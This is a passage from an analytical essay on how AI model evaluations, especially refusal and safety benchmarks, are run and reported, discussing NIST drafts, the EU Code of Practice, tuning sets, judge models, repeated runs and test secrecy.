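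The guide never recommends random settings. It asks evaluators who try several prompts to document how each change affected the results, but documenting that search is not the same as estimating how much the score varies across reasonable prompts.

The last three rows are partly a matter of scope, because the guide covers language models, not image or text detectors, but a system prompt is within that scope. The Network asks evaluators to record "all relevant protocol settings", which should include the system prompt. However, evaluators can only list a setting if they know it is relevant, so nobody would have listed Beyer and colleagues' missing whitespace token.

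A log of the exact input avoids this difficulty. The Network wants evaluators to keep full logs, including model inputs, but "input" can mean either the original request from the dataset or the processed version that reached the model. If a log contains the token IDs and resized image that reached the model, another team can find a missing token or an unreadable screenshot. Neither error is visible in a log of the original request alone. Evaluators using a hosted model can't save the processed input, so they can log only what they sent and the token count that the service reports.

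### Tuning sets and small checks

Evaluators who adjust prompts should not report a score on the items they used for the adjustment. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests dividing a benchmark into three parts:

- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items, for reading the model's answers by hand
- a tuning set with 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and other settings
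- an evaluation set with the remaining 20–30%, for the final score.

These shares are a poor fit for small safety benchmarks. With 100 requests, the evaluation set would contain only 20 to 30 requests, and a rate near 50% would have a 95% margin of error of 18 to 22 percentage points. That is too few requests to detect the 14-point gap between Beyer and colleagues' set-ups. The Network does say that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets is what usually matters. An evaluator who uses one prompt fixed in advance doesn't need a tuning set.

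The advice on faulty software has a similar weakness. The Network warns that wrong chat templates, reduced numerical precision and bugs in the serving software can degrade a model in ways that are hard to see in total scores. It recommends comparing results on the exploratory set with the developer's published scores. That set has only five items, which is enough to catch a model that produces gibberish but too few to catch an error of a few percentage points. If a bug lowered a model's accuracy from 96% to 90%, about the size of the error in the joint math test, the model would still answer all five items correctly 59% of the time, compared with 82% without the bug.

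The tuning set, if there is one, would work better for this purpose. Refusal tests pose a further difficulty because a developer may not have published a score for the same requests. The evaluator can then compare only with the transcripts.

Other parts of the procedure would have caught known errors. The Network wants evaluators to record the model version, the hosting company and the exact version of the test code with each log. If Gringras had checked the model name in every record at the start, the 2,000 answers from an older Gemini would probably not have entered the first results. Small trial runs and reading the transcripts would also have revealed that answer options were missing on BBQ, which is how Gringras eventually found the error.

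The Australian government took part in writing the guide. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from its Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives a shorter list of what to record: the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods. That is a reasonable minimum, although a team could satisfy it with a description as vague as "default settings".

### Refusal tests are out of scope

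The Network's guide excludes tests of safeguards, such as refusal testing. It also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The guide therefore doesn't cover how to standardize most of the safety tests discussed here. The Network may address these subjects in future publications.

The exclusion matters because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. If a model declines to answer a chemistry question, the evaluator learns little about its knowledge of chemistry. The Network therefore allows evaluators to adjust prompts over several runs to reduce refusals when they want to measure the upper limit of an ability. In a refusal test, those adjustments would remove the behavior being measured.

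In RefusalBench, DeepSeek R1 seemed to refuse fewer protein-design requests when a system prompt described it as a helpful research assistant than when it had no system prompt. An evaluator testing whether R1 can design proteins should probably use that prompt, but it would be wrong to report the result as the refusal rate of a product without it.

Much of the guide's advice, such as using a common scorer, collecting several answers per request and keeping full logs, also applies to tests of refusals. But evaluators of refusals need harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and the guide has no advice on that.

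The Network suggests searching transcripts for refusal phrases by keyword when there are too many to read. This works for finding transcripts that deserve a closer look, but Gringras found that it doesn't work for scoring them. The Network asks evaluators to validate model-based scanners against human labels but doesn't repeat this advice for keyword searches, which need validation at least as much.

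The Box Commons makes a related complaint about NIST's draft, which covers ability, security and robustness but not safe behavior as a separate subject. Its examples of unsafe behavior include an agent exceeding its authority and one handling a user in crisis badly. The group has an interest here because it promotes certification of this kind of behavior, but the distinction is sound, since a model can understand a request perfectly and still respond badly.

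NIST has meanwhile turned to uplift tests, which the Network left out. These tests measure how much a model's help improves what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring uplift in November, and comments are open until February 22.

### What the EU's code requires

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Developers could try to achieve these properties with many different settings.

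Internal validity means the result reflects the system and not a fault in the procedure. The attack on Llama-2 without its whitespace token lacked internal validity. External validity means the test results also hold in real use. A test script that shrinks screenshots threatens external validity if the product receives them at full size.

Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the test gets consistent results. It doesn't guarantee either of the other two, since the same bug can recur in every run.

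The requirements can also conflict. For external validity, a test should use the system prompt, image processing and filters of the real product. But a company can change any of these without notice, and then nobody can reproduce the result. An open-weight model on the evaluator's own computers stays the same, but it may lack the filters that protect customers, such as the one that caused most of the Anthropic models' refusals in RefusalBench.

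Two developers could therefore both make a serious effort to satisfy the three requirements and still publish scores that can't be compared. That isn't necessarily a failure of the Code, since comparison between developers is secondary if the Code's purpose is to determine whether each developer has adequate evidence about its own model. But a customer choosing between their models needs more specific requirements.

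### Requests for stronger reporting

Princeton University's comment recommends that NIST treat reliability as a goal alongside accuracy. It reports more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, done mostly to find out how dependably the models work as agents. It divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, which covers how severe the failures are.

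An example illustrates their case for repeated runs. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of attempts at 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 70 tasks and always fails the other 30, while the second has a 70% chance of completing each task. After five runs, the first agent will have completed 70 tasks in every run, and the second only about 17. An average score doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone who wants to give an agent only the tasks it can do.

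The researchers therefore ask evaluators to report how much results on each task vary between runs. In refusal tests, this would distinguish a model that always answers the same few harmful requests from one that occasionally answers any harmful request.

They also want evaluators to vary the wording of requests, the format of data and the condition of the software. In their tests, agents often coped with real faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but were vulnerable to reworded requests. NIST's draft already mentions sensitivity to prompts, but the researchers consider the problem more widespread than the draft suggests.

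The evidence is preliminary, as they acknowledge, and comes from a limited set of benchmarks. The models tested were released between early 2024 and late 2025, so the exact amounts are out of date. The request doesn't depend on those amounts, because repeated runs will show whether newer models are more reliable.

More importantly, consistency alone isn't a measure of safety, since a model that answers every harmful request is perfectly consistent. Faulty scoring can also make a reliable system look unreliable. When the Princeton University researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from one benchmark, the predictability scores of almost all agents improved. This supports checking the scorer before spending money on extra runs.

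Eighteen civil-society groups asked for a different safeguard in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The alliance had tested whether language models steer home buyers to different areas because of race. Staff who audited the raw data by hand found faulty prompt templates and invented information that the automated scoring had missed.

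NFHA also warns that a company may withdraw the judge model in the middle of a long-running evaluation. A new judge can make results no longer comparable with earlier ones, even if the system under test hasn't changed. The groups ask for a written plan for replacing the judge. The simplest plan is to keep all the old answers and have the new judge score a sample of them, so that evaluators can measure how the two judges' scores differ. An open-weight judge would reduce the risk, because evaluators can keep a copy.

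### Cost, secrecy and leaked tests

The best objection to longer reporting requirements is that small organizations can't afford them. A test with 400 requests needs 400 answers per model if each request runs once. If each request is worded five ways and each wording runs five times, the test needs 10,000 answers per model, and a judge has to assess every one. The Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have little money, but leaves open which of its recommendations they should prioritize and whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

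That objection applies to testing more settings, but hardly at all to disclosing the ones used. The software already has the template, temperature and judge prompt in its configuration, so saving them takes almost no work. A small team that can test only one setting can still publish it and limit its claims to that setting.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because developers may train on published test items, deliberately or by accident. The Network notes that training on a benchmark's format can also raise scores, so publishing the prompt layout carries a similar risk. It suggests keeping questions or answers private, but the full transcripts that the Princeton University researchers request would reveal both. Transcripts of successful attacks may also contain the harmful instructions that the model was supposed to withhold.

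NIST's new testing program, AITE, keeps its test data secret. Models can't see the data in advance, which should make scores harder to inflate, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The program starts with vision-language models, and Executive Gov reports that its first three tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Image size could easily affect scores on such tasks, so outsiders will need to know how NIST prepares the images even if they can't see them.

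An evaluator can keep the test items private and still publish the settings, including the resizing code and the judge's instructions, along with a few sample items that are not in the test. It can also number the hidden items and publish results under those numbers, so that teams with access can compare results item by item. If the exact layout is sensitive, the evaluator can release it after the test and use a different one next time.

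Common procedures also work less well for organizations with unusual needs. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) therefore offers a four-stage method for organizations to design their own assessments. This suits a hospital or bank that wants to know whether a system works for its own purposes. But two organizations that follow the method could design entirely different tests, and their scores would not be comparable without a detailed account of both.

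Standard templates could make such accounts easier to read. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* describes draft NIST templates for documenting models and datasets, which are open for comment until September 16, 2026. A template for evaluation results would be most useful if it asked for specific values, such as "longest edge reduced to 1024 pixels", because answering yes to "Were the images preprocessed?" would not help anyone repeat the test.
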